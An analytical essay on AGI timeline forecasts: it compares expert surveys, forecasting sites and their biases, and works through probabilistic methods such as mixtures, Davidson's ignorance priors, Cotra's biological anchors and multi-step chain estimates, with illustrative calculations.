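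AAAI (2025) invited its whole community to take part, and 475 people did. About two-thirds worked mainly in universities and 19% in companies, and about a fifth of all respondents were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied systems, while AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality* reports 36% for another topic. If the AGI questions drew a similar share, the 76% is out of roughly 150 to 260 people. That is enough people to rule out luck as the source of the majority, but those who chose the topic may differ from those who skipped it.

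### Asking which method will work

An AAAI survey asked what minimum share of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic, and 61.8% of those who answered said at least half. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that the vast majority also doubted that neural networks alone would reach human-level intelligence. Marcus can fairly claim that most respondents agreed with him. But it isn't clear what it means for a system to be "half symbolic", and a few months after the survey, Gemini reached the gold-medal standard in olympiad mathematics without a formal checker.

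The news site Cybernews asked about methods again in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 52.4% of the survey's 103 respondents, all of whom had written or contributed to AI papers, thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Another 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. The sceptical majority is much smaller than AAAI's, but this doesn't show that researchers have changed their minds, because Cybernews asked different people a different question. With only 103 respondents, even a random sample could be off by ten percentage points.

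Cybernews also asked about dates, and the two sets of answers are more informative together. It defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. On that definition, 23 people said AGI already exists, 25 expected it within two years and 20 expected it in three to five. That makes 68, but only 47 people thought current methods would or might be enough, and two gave none of the three answers about methods. So at least 19 people thought both that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and that it is here or less than about five years away. Belief in a missing idea clearly doesn't commit anyone to a long wait. (Respondents were more doubtful about superintelligence, for which 69.6% thought a breakthrough necessary, as Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports.)

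### Dates and definitions

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the fourth survey, which collected answers in December 2024 but was not published until September 2026. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

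When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for machines beating people at every task. This makes little sense, because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could do every job. Sarma and colleagues attribute a similar gap in the 2023 survey to the time businesses need to adopt new machines. That can't be the whole explanation, since the question is about when automation becomes possible. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Sarma and colleagues also note that, even with a single definition, changing how the question is framed can move the date by 10 to 15 years.

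The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel that includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and superforecasters, who have exceptional records at predicting world events. In spring 2026 it asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's answer as 80%, with 2050 as the median year if it happens. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with 2047 as the year.

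People who quote the 2050 date often leave out the "if". An expert who gave exactly these answers would think AGI only 40% likely by 2050:

$$0.80 \times 0.50 = 0.40$$

She would reach even odds in the year when the conditional probability is $0.50/0.80$, or 62.5%. The experts put that probability at 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, which suggests about 2057. This date is approximate because it treats a group's medians as one person's opinion.

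On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the dates are much earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that its users' estimates have fallen from about 50 years away to about five, even for a version of AGI that has to pass a robotics test. In late July 2026, Metaculus's question list showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system.

| Forecast | Answers from | What has to happen | Date |
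|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | December 2024 | Machines could take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that a system outperforms top professionals in all non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
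| Metaculus, weak | July 2026 | A system passes a set of tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus, strong | July 2026 | A system passes harder tests, including robotics | 2032 |

The AI Impacts dates also depend on its analysts' choices. Each respondent gives only three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that an analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Suppose that in 2025 a respondent gives a 10% chance by 2035 and a 30% chance by 2045. Two standard curves, the Weibull and the lognormal, can pass exactly through both points. The Weibull reaches 50% in 2054 and the lognormal in 2057, but they reach 90% in 2083 and about 2130. Readers can therefore trust the middle of such a forecast more than its far end.

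### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Over a third placed it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. Herbert Simon's twenty-year forecast fits this pattern. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts and like the ones that had already failed.

In later surveys, the predicted date hasn't kept receding. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by a date between 2040 and 2050. More than a decade later, the dates from AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute are in the same range. Müller and Bostrom also used a much easier definition than the newer surveys did, a machine that can do most human professions as well as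 a typical person.

Forecasts of the next few years are easier to score, and experts have done badly on some of them. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached that standard in July 2025. This miss alone proves little, because the tournament had 172 questions and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see a few events happen that she gave a 2% chance.

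But a more recent forecast looks too cautious as well. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest time horizon at 80% success that METR would measure by the end of the year. The median expert predicted that it would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4. Before the survey closed, METR published a value of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts didn't expect an 8-hour horizon until 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes about one and a quarter doublings, so their two answers imply that the doubling time would soon rise from a few months to more than two years. They may have expected progress to slow abruptly in 2027, but it is more likely that many of them didn't compare the two answers. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which the institute published before this survey, had already concluded from recent benchmark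 results that the panel's median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

Both these forecasts concern mathematics or programming, where software can often check the answers. A forecaster has good reason to expect faster progress on such tasks than the median expert predicts, but less reason to move the panel's AGI date earlier by the same amount. This is because AGI also requires work that no program can grade, and hardly any forecasts about such work have been scored.

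It is tempting to extend the trend in the survey dates themselves. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of forecasters and finds that all of them shortened their estimates in recent years. In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, though only eight years had passed. But a consistent forecaster can't expect to revise her probability in a particular direction. For any event $A$, such as AGI by 2040,

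$$P_{\text{now}}(A) = E[P_{\text{later}}(A)]$$

If a researcher expects next year's evidence to persuade her that AGI is closer, she should already believe it is. Repeated forecast revisions in one direction suggest that researchers have been slow to react to evidence, or that AI progress surprised them several times. We can't predict their next revision from either explanation.

### Who answers, and what they have at stake

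AI Impacts sent its latest survey to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (about 10%), of which 1,580 were usable. A low response rate can skew the results if people's views affect whether they reply. If a third of researchers expect AGI early and are twice as likely to reply as the rest, they will make up half of the respondents. A commenter in the discussion of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), which covers the previous round, argues that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about differences between those groups, but it doesn't show whether people with different opinions within each group were equally likely to reply.

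The survey also has a bias in the other direction. Portfolio notes that it probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its names. Those researchers have probably seen more of the newest models than anyone else. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that 17 of the 25 researchers interviewed expected companies or governments to keep more of their most capable research systems for internal use. If those 17 are right, outside experts will increasingly have to base their judgments on old evidence.

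Company employees also have more to gain from short timelines. Fortune points out that such predictions help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on hardware. And someone who thinks AGI is close has an extra reason to join a company building it, so opinions inside the companies would lean towards short timelines even if every employee gave an honest forecast.

University researchers have a stake in the answer too. AAAI reports that AI researchers are moving to companies, where computing power is easier to get, and that this raises questions about the role of academic research. A professor with a few dozen chips might find a missing idea, but can contribute little if progress depends on scale. AAAI was also founded in 1979, when explicit rules dominated the field, so its members may be unusually sympathetic to symbolic methods. LeCun and Sutskever have an even more direct interest,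 since both have founded laboratories and raised large sums on the premise that current methods lack something.

Badly designed questions can mislead even a careful panel. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that the slowest of three scenarios offered for 2030 already described something close to AGI. Panellists who expected little progress had no suitable answer. The institute had also asked what share of the panel would later choose each scenario, but reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios. It corrected the wording after critics complained. The 2026 AGI question is better because panellists could give any probability and any year, but it still asks them to predict what the panel will think.

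### When people disagree about the same data

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The two parts add up as variances:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{within}} + \sigma^2_{\text{between}}$$

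Suppose a typical expert's forecast has a standard deviation of 10 years, and the experts' central dates also have a standard deviation of 10 years. The combined forecast then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200}$, or about 14 years. Someone who adopts one expert's range will be overconfident and should make it about 40% wider, unless they have a good reason to trust that expert more than the others.

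Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. This can happen even when nobody makes an arithmetic mistake. Suppose two researchers start at even odds that current methods are enough, and both think METR's trend was 80% likely if they are. The first thinks the trend was only 20% likely if they aren't, so her probability that they are enough rises to 80%. The second thinks the trend was 70% likely even if they aren't, so his rises only to 53%. They disagree about how often a method that will eventually stall looks this good beforehand, and there are too few past cases to settle that. A forecaster who can't say which of them has the better estimate shouldn't adopt either one's probability.

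The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed mostly agreed about the near future. They expected AI agents to get better at programming, mathematics and eventually AI development, and their predictions diverged only after the point at which agents develop AI by themselves. If experts who disagree about whether current methods are enough for human-level general intelligence all expect better programming agents, seeing those agents arrive will change few minds. Surveys would be more useful if they asked each expert how likely a specific result would be if current methods are enough, and how likely it would be if they aren't. Unlike a list of predicted dates, the answers would show which experiments could reduce the disagreement.

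## How to put a probability on an untested path

People who have to plan for AGI can't wait until the experts agree, so they need their own probability. They could divide the possibilities into cases, start from how long other ambitious projects took, estimate how much computing power AGI needs, or multiply the chances of each step needed to reach it. People using these methods have put the chance of AGI by the early 2040s at under 1% to 70%. Most of that difference comes from a few inputs in each calculation.

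### Dividing the possibilities into cases

A forecaster can list several hypotheses about what AGI requires, chosen so that exactly one of them is true, and estimate the chance of AGI under each. She then weights each chance by how probable the hypothesis is and adds up the results, which gives a *mixture*:

$$P(\text{AGI by 2035}) = \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(\text{AGI by 2035} \mid H_i)$$

Suppose she gives a 40% chance that current methods are enough, 40% that AGI needs a few more ideas within deep learning, and 20% that it needs a new foundation. Suppose she also thinks the chance of AGI by 2035 is 80% if current methods are enough, 35% if a few ideas are missing and 8% if the foundation is wrong. Then

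$$0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.35 + 0.2 \times 0.08 = 0.32 + 0.14 + 0.016 \approx 0.48$$

These figures are illustrative. The 80% allows for delays, since a shortage of money, chips or electricity can hold up even a method that works. The 8% allows for a lucky discovery like nuclear fission, which was discovered only four years before the first reactor.

She can find out which inputs matter by changing one at a time:

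| Input | Range | Chance of AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that current methods are enough | 20% to 60% | 37% to 58% |
| Chance by 2035 if current methods are enough | 60% to 95% | 40% to 54% |
| Chance by 2035 if a few ideas are missing | 15% to 60% | 40% to 58% |
| Chance by 2035 if AGI needs a new foundation | 2% to 20% | 46% to 50% |

(When the probability in the top row changes, the other two hypotheses share what remains in the same two-to-one proportion as before.)

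The chance of finding a new foundation by 2035 hardly affects the answer. Even a tenfold increase adds less than four percentage points, because the hypothesis that a new foundation is needed has a weight of only 20%. How quickly researchers could find a few missing ideas matters almost as much as whether they need any, yet people argue far more about the need.

The definition of AGI also affects the weights. A forecaster who adopts Chollet's standard of learning as efficiently as a person might put only 20% on current methods being enough, 50% on a few ideas being missing, and 30% on a new foundation being needed. If she keeps the same conditional probabilities, her overall probability drops to 36%.

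The mixture also shows how she should change her mind if AGI doesn't come. If 2035 ends without it, the probability that current methods are enough falls from 40% to 15%:

$$\frac{0.4 \times (1 - 0.8)}{1 - 0.476} \approx 0.15$$

The probability that a few ideas are missing rises to about 50%, and that AGI needs a new foundation, to 35%. A forecaster who still gave current methods a 40% chance in 2036 would have to explain why she had earlier expected them to work so quickly.

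Dwarkesh Patel (2023) used only two cases in *Will scaling work?*, which he wrote as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. The sceptic calculates that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need about 100,000 times more text than exists, and says nobody has shown how models could make up the shortfall by generating their own training data. The believer replies that performance has improved steadily as computing power grew by eight orders of magnitude, and that developers could scale up GPT-4 another 10,000-fold before spending 1% of the world's annual output.

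Patel ended with a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the sceptic was right about LLMs and anything like them. These add up to 100%, so they exclude the possibility that the approach succeeds later, such as in 2045. They also omit AGI arriving by another route, which he wrote would probably take much longer. Suppose the approach has a 70% chance of working at all and, if it works, a 90% chance of producing AGI by 2040. If it doesn't work, suppose other routes have a 10% chance of producing AGI by then. The total probability of AGI by 2040 is then $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1$, or 66%.

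Patel tied his estimate to something researchers could test. His sceptic complained that no one had used reinforcement learning to increase a model's underlying abilities, and DeepSeek's results in mathematics have since partly answered that complaint. Patel's 70% should rise to 81% if those results were 1.8 times as likely under the believer's view as under the sceptic's. A critic could put the ratio closer to 1, since answers in mathematics can be checked automatically.

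The main objection to mixtures is that the line between the cases moves, as it did when reasoning at length became part of current methods. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the 40% but mean different things by it. They can partly fix this by writing down a dated list of current methods, but they still have no formula for choosing the weights. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as point estimates. A mixture suits that purpose because a planner can prepare for each case without settling its exact weight.

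### Starting from ignorance

A forecaster who distrusts everyone's opinions about methods could start from the fact that researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956 and haven't succeeded. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asks what someone should believe if she had been isolated since 1956 and knew only how much effort went into AI each year and that AGI had not arrived. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

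Davidson begins with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has failed $n$ times and we know nothing else about it, the rule gives the next attempt a $1/(n+2)$ chance of success. The first attempt therefore has a 50% chance. If each year of research counts as an attempt, the rule implies that the founders of AI had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, which is too high for an ambitious research project.

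He therefore replaces the one half with a much smaller first-year chance, $f$. He assumes that the yearly chance of success is constant but unknown, and each failure makes the higher values less believable. In his preferred version, the chance of success in the next year after $n$ failed years is

$$\frac{1}{1/f + n}$$

With $f = 1/300$ and 70 failed years, this is $1/370$, or about 0.27%. To find the chance over the next ten years, we multiply the chances of failing in each year, and nearly everything cancels:

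$$1 - \frac{369}{370} \times \frac{370}{371} \times \cdots \times \frac{378}{379} = 1 - \frac{369}{379} \approx 2.6\%$$

Davidson got the 1/300 by comparing AGI with other projects. He listed 11 ambitious technologies that scientists had set out to develop, and the median time to success was 75 years. Since a list of successes leaves out the failures, he assumed a more cautious 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to $f = 1/300$. Famous mathematical conjectures suggest a higher figure, about 1/170, which is the share of open ones that mathematicians solve each year. Davidson calls all these comparisons weak and accepts anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100. That range gives a 0.9% to 5.6% chance of AGI over the next ten years.

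Under the formula, 70 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370, because someone who started with a figure as low as 1/300 never expected quick success. People have been promising AGI since the 1950s, but their failures alone don't justify a very low probability.

So far the calculation treats every year alike, though far more people work on AI now than in 1974, with vastly more computing power. Davidson also tried other definitions of an attempt. In one, an attempt is a 1% increase in the total research done so far, and in another, it is a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. We don't know, to within many orders of magnitude, how much research or computing power AGI will take, so he expects each doubling to bring a similar amount of progress, and he therefore uses percentages. A year in which computing power grows by 10% contains about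 10 attempts, and one in which it triples contains about 110.

These changes raise his central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8% when the input is research, and to 15% when it is computing power. His overall estimate is 8%. He too used a mixture, giving each of the three versions an initial weight of 30% and leaving 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible.

Some of these inputs are now out of date. In his more conservative case for computing power, the largest training run in 2036 would cost $100 million. OpenAI has already used more than 100,000 chips in one run, and at $2 an hour for each chip, a run of that size would cost $100 million in three weeks. A new calculation would include many more attempts by 2036, but it would also have to include the extra attempts that have already failed.

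The obvious objection is that this method ignores nearly everything we know about AI. It would give the same 2.6% if the best program in the world were still SHRDLU, which moved simulated blocks. Davidson acknowledges that he leaves out evidence about how close we are, and that some people will consider it the most important evidence. In a passage included in *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, one critic goes further and calls the framework "useless" because AI research has no clear-cut "first trial". Davidson replies that his results come from the inputs and don't require research to be literally a series of trials.

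His estimate works better as a starting point than as a forecast. To move from 2.6% to the 48% in the mixture, a forecaster would need evidence that is about 34 times as likely if AGI is coming within a decade as if it isn't. If she thinks recent progress provides that evidence, she should be able to say which results do.

### Measuring the distance in computing power

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI and when developers would be able to afford it. A *transformative* AI would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so it isn't quite the same target as AGI. Her report became the most influential forecast of its time. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) looks back at it.

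Nobody knew how much computation was needed, so Cotra took several estimates from biology, known as anchors. The lowest is the computation a human brain does while a person grows up. As Davidson explains, if a brain does the equivalent of $10^{15}$ operations a second, it does about $10^{24}$ in its first 30 years. The highest is the computation done by all the nervous systems that ever evolved, about $10^{41}$ operations. Between these are estimates for a network comparable to the brain that has to learn tasks lasting seconds, hours or years. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and reserved some for the possibility that none of them was right.

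In simplified form, the chance of success by year $T$ is

$$P(T) = \sum_i w_i \, P\!\left(R_i \le C_0\, g^{\,T-2020}\right)$$

where $R_i$ is the computation that anchor $i$ requires and $w_i$ is its weight. $C_0$ is the computation used for the largest model in 2020, GPT-3, or about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations. The growth factor $g$ combines increases in computing power with improvements in algorithms, which let developers do more with the same chips. The weights add up to less than 1 because of the share Cotra held back.

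The time it takes to reach a requirement is $\ln(R/C_0)/\ln g$ years. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra's assumptions amounted to growth of about 3.6 times a year, while the true figure has been about 10.7. It also puts the distance from GPT-3 to AGI at roughly twelve orders of magnitude. With those figures, developers would reach each requirement in these years:

| Computation required | Growth of 3.6 times a year | Growth of 10.7 times a year |
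|---|---|---|
| A human brain's first 30 years ($10^{24}$) | 2021 | 2021 |
| Twelve orders of magnitude beyond GPT-3 ($3 \times 10^{35}$) | 2042 | 2032 |
| All of evolution ($10^{41}$) | 2052 | 2037 |

Suppose a forecaster in 2020 had given these rows weights of 10%, 60% and 20%, with 10% for none of them. At the slower rate, her chance of success by 2035 would have been 10%, and at the faster rate it would have been 70%. (Cotra spread each anchor over a range of values, so her probabilities changed more gradually than this.)

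Most of Cotra's error came from one input. She expected better algorithms to make computing power about 30% more effective each year, but the real gain was about 200%. Her main source was a study of image recognition, and she said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. The anchors, which drew most of the ridicule, made much less difference. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model gives nearly the same dates if we drop every anchor except the one based on a human brain learning tasks that last hours to days.

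Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was wrong because he didn't trust the anchors and expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant. People couldn't build an aeroplane in 1900 but could in 1920, and they couldn't have predicted when that would change by estimating the energy a bird uses. He also argued that Cotra's date was too late whether or not deep learning was the right approach. If deep learning would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably have found something better by then.

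Astral Codex Ten finds that no such new method has appeared so far, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* also agrees with Yudkowsky about Cotra's method. It argues that she got the computation required for AGI seriously wrong, and that averaging several guesses about something nobody understands doesn't produce knowledge.

Nobody can check the requirement until AGI exists, though we can check the growth rate against data. Astral Codex Ten's more favourable view of the anchors rests partly on how far AI "subjectively feels like it still has to go", which is hardly an independent test. Holden Karnofsky, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, defended the anchors more modestly in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, arguing that they can set rough limits without giving a date. That seems reasonable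 for computation, since it would be odd if AGI needed more than evolution used. But a limit on computation doesn't limit how long AGI will take, because a developer with $10^{41}$ operations available would still need to know how to use them.

Growth might also slow long before then. At the faster rate, computing power grows about 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms account for the rest of the growth. Reaching the evolutionary requirement in 2037 would therefore take about three billion times the computing power used for GPT-3.

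In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that a prediction she made in January about software time horizons already looked too conservative by early March.

The group behind *AI 2027* now uses METR's measurements instead of biology. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that the group's original model used the trend in time horizons to estimate the computation needed for an "automated coder". A company has an automated coder when it would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. This is an improvement because time horizons are at least measurements of AI, but the forecaster still has to guess what time horizon is long enough.

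### Multiplying the steps

In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used a chain of steps to argue that transformative AGI is less than 1% likely by 2043. They required AI that could do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labour, including physical work. For this to happen, they reasoned, every one of ten steps has to succeed:

$$P(S_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } S_{10}) = P(S_1) \times P(S_2 \mid S_1) \times \cdots \times P(S_{10} \mid S_1, \dots, S_9)$$

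They put a 60% chance on inventing the right algorithms, 40% on finding a way for AGI to learn faster than people, 16% on running costs below $25 an hour, 60% on cheap and capable robots, and 46% on a massive expansion of chip and power production. Multiplied together, these five give about 1.1%. The other five steps were to avoid being derailed by regulation, delays that AI causes, war, pandemics and economic depression. The chance of avoiding all five was 38%, which brought the total down to 0.4%.

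The formula is correct if each estimate really takes the earlier successes into account. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said that theirs did, but it is very hard to do this properly. Suppose we think there is an even chance that AGI is fairly easy, in which case each of ten steps is 90% likely, and an even chance that it is hard, in which case each is 30% likely. Taken alone, each step has a 60% chance, and multiplying ten of these gives

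$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.6\%$$

But the steps aren't independent, because if one succeeds, AGI is probably easy and the others are more likely to succeed too. The correct answer is

$$0.5 \times 0.9^{10} + 0.5 \times 0.3^{10} \approx 17\%$$

This is almost 30 times as high, though every step has the same 60% chance on its own. A forecaster who conditioned properly would raise her estimate to 75% for the second step and to nearly 90% for the last. That feels like optimism to most people, so they tend to stay too close to 60%.

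Critics also object that a chain leaves out alternative routes. An AGI that learned more slowly than people could still be transformative if thousands of copies shared what they learned, and robots are necessary only if the definition includes physical work. Suppose we therefore raise the learning step to 80% and drop the robot step. Suppose we also raise the chance of low running costs to 40% and of enough chips and power to 70%, assuming companies would invest enormous sums once they had working algorithms. The total rises from 0.4% to about 5% with the other estimates unchanged.

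Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver described six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican nominee. Even odds at each stage gave Trump a chance of about 2%, but he won the nomination. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, but Trump's success in the early stages was good evidence that he would survive the later ones.

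Davidson also modelled AGI as a chain of goals, each with its own ignorance prior, but got a different result. The chance of AGI was very low in the first decades, but after that it stayed within a factor of two of his simpler model's estimate. He didn't assume that all the goals were still ahead, because an ignorant forecaster can't rule out that only one remains.

Still, a chain is useful for finding obstacles that an enthusiast might forget. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 30% chance that war would derail AGI and a 30% chance that regulation would, and scaling laws account for neither. Anyone who thinks the overall probability is too low can also point to the step she would change.

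### Allowing for a flawed argument

All four calculations assume that the reasoning behind them is sound. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained in *Probing the Improbable* why this matters most when the answer is close to zero. Physicists had argued that a new particle collider had only a minute chance of destroying the Earth. But if an argument gives a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, and one in a thousand such arguments contains a serious mistake, most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. If $A$ means that the argument is sound, then

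$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

The post *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), originally called "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", is a good case to try this on. Its author puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000, and perhaps less than 1 in 10,000. Suppose the argument is 95% likely to be sound, and that without it we would give AGI a 20% chance by then. The total is

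$$0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.2 \approx 1.1\%$$

This total is 11 times the author's upper figure, and more than 90% of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. The author would have to be more than 99.5% sure of the argument to keep the total below 1 in 1,000, and more than 99.95% sure to keep it below 1 in 10,000.

The argument has strengths. Its central claim is that general intelligence means learning quickly, and that current AI learns very slowly. DeepMind's AlphaStar, for example, practised the game StarCraft II for the equivalent of 60,000 years. The author's deliberately high estimate for a professional player is 23 years, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times as fast. The author adds that developers can't make up the difference with more data, because hardly any exists for many skills. Therapists, for instance, rarely record their sessions.

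Another of the author's reasons has already failed. The author asked why LLMs had never produced one correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field, and doubted that a million times more training would change that. Within a year, Planned Obsolescence was describing a flurry of news about AI proving dozens of esoteric theorems. The author also cites Toby Ord's calculation that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. This is a serious obstacle to scaling up reinforcement learning, but not to less energy-intensive methods that researchers might find. Given these gaps, 95% is generous, and using 80% instead makes the total about 4%.

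The author also admits to not knowing whether the necessary discoveries will come soon or take more than a century ("Who knows?"). More fundamentally, that uncertainty is inconsistent with being 99.9% sure that they won't come within seven years. With $f = 1/300$, Davidson's formula gives about a 1.9% chance of AGI over seven years. To get 1 in 1,000, $f$ would have to be about 1/7,000, which means expecting in 1956 that AGI would probably take thousands of years.

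The author considered a less extreme figure but rejected it as "herding", or copying other forecasters. That is a fair worry, but allowing for mistakes in an argument isn't copying, and it would be just as necessary if nobody else had made a forecast. A better defence would be to reject the 20%. Without the argument, a forecaster might give only a 5% chance if AGI must learn as efficiently as a person. The total would then be about 0.35%, still more than three times the author's upper figure.

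The test is at least as hard on people who are nearly certain that AGI is close. Suppose someone extrapolates the trends in computing power and time horizons, and concludes that AGI is 99.9% likely by the end of 2032. If we again suppose that the argument is 95% likely to be sound and that the chance is otherwise 20%, we get

$$0.95 \times 0.999 + 0.05 \times 0.2 \approx 95.9\%$$

The chance that AGI doesn't arrive by then has risen about 41-fold, from 0.1% to 4.1%. The correction is larger than for the sceptic because 20% is further from 99.9% than from 0.1%.

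Here too, 95% is generous. The argument assumes that the trends will continue for six more years and carry over to work that no program can check, and there is only partial evidence that they will carry over. If the argument is 70% likely to be sound, the total falls to 76%. That is still high, but someone who planned as if AGI were certain would be unprepared for the other 24%.

The probability a reader gives to Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 depends heavily on how much she trusts the argument for it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits Anthropic for making the prediction but gives it only about a 6% chance of coming true under a more precise definition. A reader might take 6% as the probability if Anthropic's argument is unsound and 90% as the probability if it is sound. Her overall estimate would then be 31% if she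 thinks the argument is 30% likely to be sound, but 10% if she thinks it is only 5% likely to be sound.
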